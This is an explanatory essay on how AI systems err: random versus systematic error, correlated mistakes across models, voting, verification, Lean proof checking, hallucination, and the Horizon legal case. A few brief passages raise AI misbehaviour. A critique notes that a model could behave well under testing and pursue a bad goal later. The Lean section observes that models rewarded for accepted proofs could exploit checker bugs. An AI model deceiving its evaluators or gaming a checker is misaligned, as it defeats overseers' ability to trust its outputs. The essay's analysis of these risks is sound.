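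error-incoherence = total variance over all the questions / total error over all the questions

A score of 0 means every error is consistent, and a score of 1 means all the error comes from variance. Statisticians usually measure bias and variance by training a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and ran it repeatedly, generally collecting at least 30 answers per question.

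The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions; MMLU, which covers general knowledge; and SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real software. The researchers also asked the models questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being switched off.

On all these tasks, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the team also compared answers to the same question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but the longer answers had higher error-incoherence. But telling the models to reason for longer usually reduced incoherence slightly.

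The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their random error (variance).

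Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In a summary on Anthropic's blog, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They also say that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, greater capability could reduce every other source of error and leave mainly the bias from that goal, so they want more research on how training goals go wrong.

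### Criticism of the measure

The most detailed criticism is *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post by a user called RobertM. It points out that the share of error that comes from variance doesn't show how much error there is. By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" even though it hardly ever errs, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent.

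The arithmetic for a two-answer question supports this objection. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0, so the target is 1. If a model is right with probability *p*, its average score is *p*. Its squared bias is (1 − *p*)², its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the two add up to 1 − *p*. Dividing the variance by the total gives *p*, so the share of error from variance equals the model's accuracy. A model that is right 40% of the time scores 0.40 for incoherence, and one that is right 99% of the time scores 0.99.

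Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different formula, based on probabilities, but report that a squared-error version gave similar results. Larger models could therefore score as more incoherent partly because they are more accurate. Higher accuracy can't easily explain why incoherence rose with longer reasoning, because the models were less accurate on the questions that took more reasoning.

The share also doesn't reflect severity. An agent that misnames a file and one that deletes a customer's records may each fail one test, and both failures count equally.

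In a reply to the post, one of the researchers said "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, said the team had revised the blog post to make clear that the measure is relative and separate from how often a model errs.

RobertM also objects to drawing conclusions about future systems from these tests. A model that deliberately behaved well during testing would show no consistent pursuit of a bad goal, even if it pursued one later. A commenter defends the study's relevance, arguing that a model that had become very good at pursuing goals but had the wrong one should mostly fail in consistent ways, so inconsistent failures are at least weak evidence against that. This seems right for models that aren't hiding anything, but the tests can't identify those models.

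*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of longer reasoning. A short argument may support only one or two of a question's possible answers, while a longer one can make more of them look plausible. If so, the pattern comes from the questions rather than the models. A user would still see more varied answers after long reasoning, but this wouldn't show that long reasoning makes a model lose track of its goal.

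Some variation in a model's answers may not be error. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference. In an earlier experiment, researchers made models choose which country's citizens to save and took the choices as evidence of preferences. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

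Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions meant to rule out both explanations and asked each model every question 20 times. Another model sorted the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold together. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Models fine-tuned on narrow tasks were much less consistent. One of them, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was.

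Their test is designed to catch only glaring contradictions, so it doesn't prove that ordinary models are coherent. But they reanalysed the data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend with model size. The claim that larger models fail less consistently therefore has much weaker support than the finding about longer reasoning.

### When one model repeats its mistake

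Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how reasoning affects wrong answers, using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning on the same weights. Althoubi ran both models in both modes on five sets of problems, with eight answers per problem, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched.

They matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on GPQA, the chance of a match rose from 61% to 74%. On 500 math problems, it rose from 30% to 49%, and the number of different answers fell from 542 to 334.

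Reasoning also made the models right more often. On average, fewer than half of the eight answers were right on 37% of problems without reasoning and on 14% with it. These effects roughly cancelled out. Across the eight models in the study, voting on the 500 mathematics problems removed about a quarter of the errors a single answer would have made, with or without reasoning.

This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding of Hägele and colleagues, who compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, while Althoubi compared reasoning with none. Althoubi also measured only how much wrong answers agree with each other, not the share of error that comes from variance. A model could make more consistent mistakes when it reasons than when it doesn't, and still become less consistent when its reasoning runs unusually long.

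Agreement between repeated runs can be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, with 50 runs for each question. On the GPQA benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer on at least 80% of runs for 77% of the cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on only 62% of the same cases, but its answer was wrong in just 36% of those.

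The participants had written their own prompts and hadn't recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated part of the test with fixed versions. Again, GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than the smaller model's did but were no more accurate. Both are older models that don't reason at length before answering, so the 48% may not be the rate for current ones.

### When different models make the same mistake

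When two language models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, so asking several models from different companies may catch fewer errors than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

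Models from the same company agreed with each other more than models from different companies did. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore be worse at catching each other's errors, even though they make fewer.

Some of this agreement may have harmless causes. If the answer key is wrong, for example, good models will agree on an answer that the test marks wrong. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) shows that a preference for certain letters can also look like shared ignorance. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, answered "A" to 81% of questions, so it appeared to know the answer whenever the correct option was A. Researchers can detect this by changing the order of the options.

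Majority voting corrects fewer errors when models tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that use language models to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003). When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and 20 careful human recruiters would have turned them down too. But if the models misjudge a good applicant in the same way, applying to more firms won't help much.

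In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an even closer link between models' errors in forecasting. Three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions about world events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spiro estimates that the three models together were equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. The usual formula for this number, 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), gives about 1.2.

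But Spiro defined a forecast's error as the probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. By that measure, two people who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. Part of the 0.77 correlation must therefore come from events that nobody could have predicted. Unpredictable events can't explain all of it, because people's forecasts on the same questions had about half the average squared error of the best model's.

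### How errors add up over many steps

An agent's task may involve hundreds of steps, and one mistake can ruin the rest. If each step has a 99.9% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a million steps, it is practically zero. An agent would need to average no more than about one error per ten million steps to have a 90% chance of completing a million without an error.

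Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reached this length with GPT-4.1 mini, whose error rate per step was far higher. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

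The researchers split the puzzle into single moves and made separate calls to the model for each. Each call contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the calls for the next step. No call contained the long history of earlier moves, which could have confused the model.

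For each move, the software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and the right answer competes with only one wrong one, the chance that the right answer wins by *k* votes is:

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is wrong. The chance of solving the whole puzzle then depends heavily on the lead required:

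| Lead required | Chance of an error on one move | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | almost 0% |
| 2 votes | about 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

Such large gains are possible only if the errors are independent. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two runs of the model never failed on the same move. But in the full puzzle, a few moves were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers found that very long or badly formatted answers were more likely to be wrong, and that accepting them led to more moves where the first two votes were both wrong. The software therefore discarded such answers and asked the model again. With these precautions, the system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

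### Why the steps had to be small

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each position fits in a prompt and has one correct next move under that strategy. Software can check whether two answers match exactly, which would be much harder with two paragraphs of legal advice. Because the researchers already knew the right moves, they could also measure the model's error rate beforehand and calculate how large a lead they needed.

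Voting on larger pieces would have taken far more model calls. If a model is right on 99% of moves and each call covers 1,000 moves, only about one answer in 23,000 will be entirely right. The software would need a huge number of answers before two correct ones matched.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether language models can carry out a very long task, and they leave open how many important problems people could split up the same way.

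Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a much shorter task on which the method fails. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of coloured pieces by sliding and jumping them. With 13 pieces of each colour, the puzzle takes only 195 moves. Pushkin and Abbé again supplied the strategy, used a separate call for each move and required a three-vote lead. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of attempts with 11 pieces per colour, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

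The model got most moves right almost every time, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. On those moves, as with the model that is right on 40% of runs, more votes only made the wrong answer more likely to win. One such move is enough to stop the whole attempt.

Pushkin and Abbé got better results by giving the model more context. When the votes on a move were split, their system prompted the model to continue for eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, then combined the results. A wrong move often led to a contradiction soon after, which gave the model a chance to correct it. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces from zero to 76%. But if every vote was for the same wrong move, the system accepted it without looking ahead.

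They also found that different models struggled with largely different moves, so a mixture of models might have helped. This is more encouraging than the studies of multiple-choice questions, in which models often chose the same attractive wrong answer. Whether a second model is a useful check depends on the task, and people can find out by testing how often both models fail on the same cases.

### Which errors each remedy can reach

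| Remedy | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Running one model several times and voting | Mistakes that are less common than the right answer | Mistakes the model makes on most runs |
| Voting among different models | Mistakes peculiar to one or a few of them | Mistakes that most of them share |
| Splitting a task into small steps and voting on each | Occasional slips, before they affect later steps | A bad plan, or a step the model usually gets wrong |
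| Comparing the answer with a test, a measurement or a reliable document | Any mistake the comparison reveals, even a consistent one | Mistakes the comparison doesn't cover |
| Changing the model, program or specification | Systematic errors that people have found and understood | Systematic errors that nobody has noticed |

Making a model deterministic isn't a remedy for random or systematic error. On a two-answer question that the model answers with a single token, always taking the most probable token gives the same answer as a majority vote over unlimited samples. A model that was right 60% of the time will always be right, and one that was right 40% of the time will always be wrong. When the model reasons at length before answering, the two methods can give different answers, because the most probable token at each step doesn't necessarily lead to the answer that would win the vote.

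Voting is also of limited use once an agent has acted. Hägele and colleagues found that combining more answers from o4-mini reduced its variance in proportion to the number of answers and left its bias unchanged, but they warn that an agent often can't undo its actions and try again. A company can run an agent five times on a refund request and take the majority decision before paying. If the first run sends the money, rejections from the four later runs won't reverse the payment.

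## Whether anyone can show that a system never errs

When a mistake can't be undone, people want to know beforehand that the system won't make it. They can run the system many times and look for failures, or try to prove that it has none.

### How much testing it takes

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

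| Failure rate to rule out | Testing needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 trials | 300 trials |
| 1 in a million trials | 3 million trials |
| 1 per million hours | about 340 years |
| 1 per billion hours | about 340,000 years |

Engineers have had to meet requirements like the last one, including a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour for some safety-critical systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*). Those demands prompted *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), which also considers how well a record without failures predicts future reliability. If a tester begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is *t* / (*t* + *s*). A system that has run for one year without failing therefore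 has an even chance of getting through the next. To have a 99% chance of getting through the next year, it would need to have run for 99 years without failing.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA (1993), considers a stricter requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that few projects can afford more than ten.

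Copies of a language model are much cheaper to run. A large company could put three million test questions to its model in a day. But somebody also has to decide whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the program. A second model could mark the answers, though it may share the first one's mistakes.

Butler and Finelli also tested whether engineers could predict a program's reliability from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. The program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and the 23rd bug would so rarely cause a failure that finding it would take about 340,000 years, which matches the figure in the table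 by coincidence. Across the six programs they examined, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Using two separately written programs reduces the testing needed only if testers can assume that the programs fail independently. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Testers could check each program's own failure rate in about four months on 100 machines, but to confirm independence by testing, they would have to watch for joint failures over billions of hours. Butler and Finelli report that experiments with several versions of the same program gave further reason to doubt the assumption.

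Testing can still support weaker claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that people can scientifically justify "relatively modest". Systems that act rarely are easier to test. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, meeting Butler and Finelli's requirement would take only about 16 days of testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they miss chances to reduce risk if they don't try.

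All these figures assume independent trials that resemble real use. Because the thermostat with the −5 threshold is deterministic, running it a million times at 8°C amounts to a single test and shows nothing about how it behaves at 3°C. When a language model samples its answers, repeating a prompt shows how often the model fails on that prompt, but not on others. Even a good sample of prompts represents only the conditions it came from, so the result may no longer hold after a distribution shift.

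### What a proof guarantees

A proof can cover every input at once. Suppose the thermostat's specification requires the heating to be on whenever the temperature is below 5°C. If the program has the right threshold, its condition is true at every temperature below 5°C, so it always switches the heating on when required. If the program has −5 instead, the proof fails because the program doesn't switch the heating on at 3°C, for example. But if the specification also has −5 by mistake, the proof succeeds even though the pipes can freeze.

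Engineers have proved much larger programs correct in this way. The best known is seL4, a kernel (the central part of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do). In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what its specification allows, so the kernel never crashes if certain assumptions hold. Testing had found 16 faults in the code, and the work on the proof uncovered another 144.

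The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of hand-written assembly code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the machine code the compiler produced, so engineers no longer had to trust the compiler, though they still had to trust the processor.

*Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (Leroy, 2009) proved that the machine-level code the CompCert compiler produces behaves as the original C program requires. If the C program multiplies where it should add, the compiled code will too.

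*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives some idea of how well such a proof prevents bugs. The researchers fed compilers large numbers of randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs to the developers. In CompCert, they found a few faults in parts that the proof didn't cover. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case where the verified part translated a program wrongly, though they found bugs of this kind in every other compiler they tested.

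Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, argued that no proof could guarantee what a computer will do. A proof starts from premises about how the machine carries out each instruction. For an abstract machine these premises are true by definition, but for a physical machine they are claims about the world that only observation can support. Fetzer accepted that people can prove a program correct relative to such premises, but denied that this amounts to a proof about a physical machine.

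The article infuriated many computer scientists, and ten of them signed a letter condemning it. Their side's best reply was that people who verify programs don't claim to prove anything about the physical hardware. A bridge designer also calculates with an idealised beam and relies on others to test the steel. The proof is still useful because it reduces a vague worry about thousands of lines of code to a short list of assumptions, which engineers can examine separately.

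Fetzer is right that no one can prove a physical machine never errs, since a faulty chip can make a correct program go wrong. But a proof can rule out design errors, which identical backup equipment does little to guard against. An attempt to prove that Ariane 5's horizontal bias always fitted into 16 bits would have failed if it had used the rocket's real trajectory, though it would have succeeded with Ariane 4's.

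### What people can prove about neural networks

A trained model is a mathematical function, so people can prove things about it too. For example, the heating model estimates the temperature as 0.6 times one sensor reading plus 0.4 times the other. If both readings are between 1 and 4°C, the estimate must also be between 1 and 4°C, so the heating comes on for every one of the infinitely many pairs of readings in that range.

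Real networks are harder to check because they contain units that apply different rules to different inputs. A common type passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each unit has two cases, so 300 of them can combine in up to 2³⁰⁰ ways, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Their method avoids checking most of the combinations.

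They tried it on a set of experimental networks for preventing collisions between aircraft, each with 300 of these units. They proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, with exact limits for what counts as close. For another network, they found a counterexample to a property it was supposed to have.

Verification tools have since handled larger networks, mostly by calculating upper and lower limits for each unit instead of working through the cases. The usual theorem is that an image classifier won't change its answer if every pixel changes by less than some small amount. This guarantees stability even when the answer is wrong, so if the classifier calls a particular wolf a dog, it will also call slightly altered pictures of the wolf a dog.

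Another method scales further, but its guarantee is statistical. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) added random noise to many copies of an image and took the classifier's most common answer. The larger the majority, the more the original image can change before a different answer could win. For 49% of the ImageNet pictures, the method gave the correct answer and guaranteed that changes up to a fixed size would not alter it.

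Rounding can undermine these results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) constructed images that changed a network's answer even though a verification tool had ruled this out. This was possible because the tool's analysis was based on exact arithmetic and didn't account for the rounding that occurs when the network runs.

People are still building tools to connect such networks with general proof software. Lean's developers list the May 2026 release of TorchLean, which links Lean, a proof-checking language, to PyTorch, a popular program for building neural networks. For a chatbot, the larger difficulty is writing the specification. An engineer can write "the estimate is below 5" as a formula, but nobody has written one for "the answer is true and helpful", so even with faster tools, no one can prove that a general language model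 always meets that specification.

### An unreliable generator with an exact checker

People can sometimes check each of a model's answers instead of proving anything about the model itself. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work by hand, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes a single multiplication, whether the answer came from a mathematician or a guess.

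With an exact checker, a model can be wrong on most attempts and still solve a problem, because the checker discards the failures. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Majority voting wouldn't work here, because the right answer would be too rare to win.

Lean, introduced in 2013, does this for mathematics. Mathematicians write a proof as code, and a computer checks each step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as addressing a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally check everything. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) explains how the company Axiom uses Lean. Researchers give Axiom's model a problem in ordinary language, the model translates the problem into Lean and writes a proof, and a separate checker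 verifies the proof.

OpenAI provided a large test of this arrangement on 6 October 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it was including Lean versions of "many of the proofs". About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean.

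OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, as the Xena post notes, so nobody had run the checker on them, and it had not approved a false proof.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some to repair proofs. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the company had warned that unformalised results might contain errors, and the mathematician Alex Townsend thought it should have announced the verified papers first. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results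 to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have not been checked in Lean, which are more than half of the total.

A paper that comes with Lean code can still contain an unchecked claim. According to the Xena post, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with such code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more.

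The formal statement may also differ from what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The post gives two lines of Lean that seem to state this but allow *a*, *b* and *c* to be 0. The Lean version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

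A reader can spot the mistake in two lines, but the post describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Lean's standard library. Running the checker can also be difficult. When Anthropic produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code, the blogger's computer ran out of memory checking it, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

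A mismatch between a Lean proof and its accompanying paper does not necessarily invalidate the result. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, so anyone who wants to use the result should rely on the code rather than the paper.

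The checker is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof only because of a fault in its kernel, the small part that does the checking. The developers say they fixed the fault an hour after receiving a report, in a passage skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

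Until then, a malicious program could have made Lean accept any theorem, including a false one. The independent checker nanoda didn't have this bug, but release notes from Lean (2026) warn that a proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. In September the developers fixed three more bugs of this type, which they had found with AI, according to the notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026). Such bugs matter more when a model writes the proof, because a mathematician is unlikely to stumble on one, whereas training that rewards a model for every accepted proof also rewards it for exploiting them.

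These weaknesses are real, but they are small compared with the error rate of unchecked answers, and they concern one small program that anyone can inspect. The method also works beyond pure mathematics. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used file-compression library, and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. The model often makes mistakes, but the proof gives its code a guarantee that most human programmers never provide.

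### Declining to answer

For most questions people ask a chatbot, no method can check exactly whether the answer is correct. The model can still avoid stating a falsehood by answering "I don't know."

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models tend to guess instead. Their argument begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They show that a model's rate of false statements must be at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. A model that generated only valid statements could also do this task, by accepting any statement to which it assigned a high probability. So a model that can't tell which statements are valid must sometimes generate invalid ones.

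Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

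This bound applies to a model that answers every question and whose probabilities roughly match the training text. Later training could teach it to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so a developer who wants a high score will train the model to guess.

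One proposal is to tell the model in each question how confident it needs to be to answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 30% sure should then abstain, because its expected score from guessing is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points. A model that is 90% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points.

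OpenAI, where Kalai works, published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By accuracy alone, the older o4-mini looks slightly better. But it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that false statements are not inevitable. A system with a calculator and a database of known answers could answer the questions they cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. A system that always said "I don't know" would never state a falsehood about the world and would be perfectly consistent, but it would be useless. A general chatbot has to give up some useful answers to avoid some false ones, and the better it can tell the two apart, the fewer useful answers it loses. Rabanser and colleagues'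 agents could tell them apart only moderately well at best.

### The legal presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales start by assuming that a computer was working correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show that it isn't. If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on the evidence has to prove that it was working.

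The law used to be stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could admit a computer's statement as evidence only if somebody showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Parliament did so in 1999, and the presumption applied from 2000.

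The Law Commission had practical reasons. Complex systems were difficult to certify, and the person who needed the evidence often had no control over the computer. A victim of fraud, for example, might depend on a bank's records but be unable to vouch for the bank's machines. The Commission also thought that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by somebody entering wrong data. Its case is now stronger in one respect, because so many prosecutions involve computer evidence. If the prosecution had to prove every system reliable, a driver caught by an accurate device might escape conviction because a certificate was missing.

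Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, showed how much harm the presumption could do. Fujitsu supplied the system, which the Post Office began introducing in 1999. When it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible. More than 900 people across the United Kingdom were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, and some went to prison. The Post Office itself was the prosecutor in about 700 of these cases.

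In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could make it report shortfalls that didn't exist. In 2015, a sub-postmaster tried to record a transfer of £8,000. When the screen appeared to freeze, the sub-postmaster pressed the key again, and the system recorded the transfer four times, leaving £24,000 unaccounted for. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single ruling in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by a special law in 2024.

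If "operating correctly" meant following the program, a court might conclude that Horizon's computers were operating correctly throughout that incident, since they recorded a transfer each time the software told them to. That conclusion would not have helped the court decide whether money was missing. The Law Commission's belief that most errors are obvious also fits badly with elusive faults, which may appear at one branch and not at thousands of others.

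A good overall record doesn't show that a system was right in a particular case either. Suppose a system covers 10,000 branches, money disappears from 50 of them, and a bug creates a false shortfall at another 50. The accounts are right at 99.5% of the branches. But the Post Office would investigate only the 100 branches whose accounts show a shortfall, and half of those sub-postmasters would be innocent.

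The Post Office had a duty to disclose what it knew about Horizon's bugs, and the Court of Appeal found that it had not done so. Defenders of the presumption can argue that this was the main failure, because with those records defendants could have challenged the evidence even under the presumption. That is true, but the presumption made concealment easier, because it required defendants to point to a fault when the Post Office held the information about faults.

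Marshall, Christie, Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues suggested a compromise in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). The side relying on computer evidence would have to disclose the system's known errors and its maintenance and change records. It would have to prove the system reliable only if these raised doubts. Honest prosecutors with a well-run system would have little extra work, and defendants would no longer have to guess what to ask for.

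In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether the presumption was still suitable. It proposed that any reform cover software-generated evidence, including evidence from AI, and gave Horizon and automated fraud detection as examples. The reform would exclude material that a device only records, such as photographs and text messages. It would also exclude breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates its result too. The call closed on 15 April 2025, and the ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". By September 2026 it had not published an outcome to the call, and the presumption remained in place.
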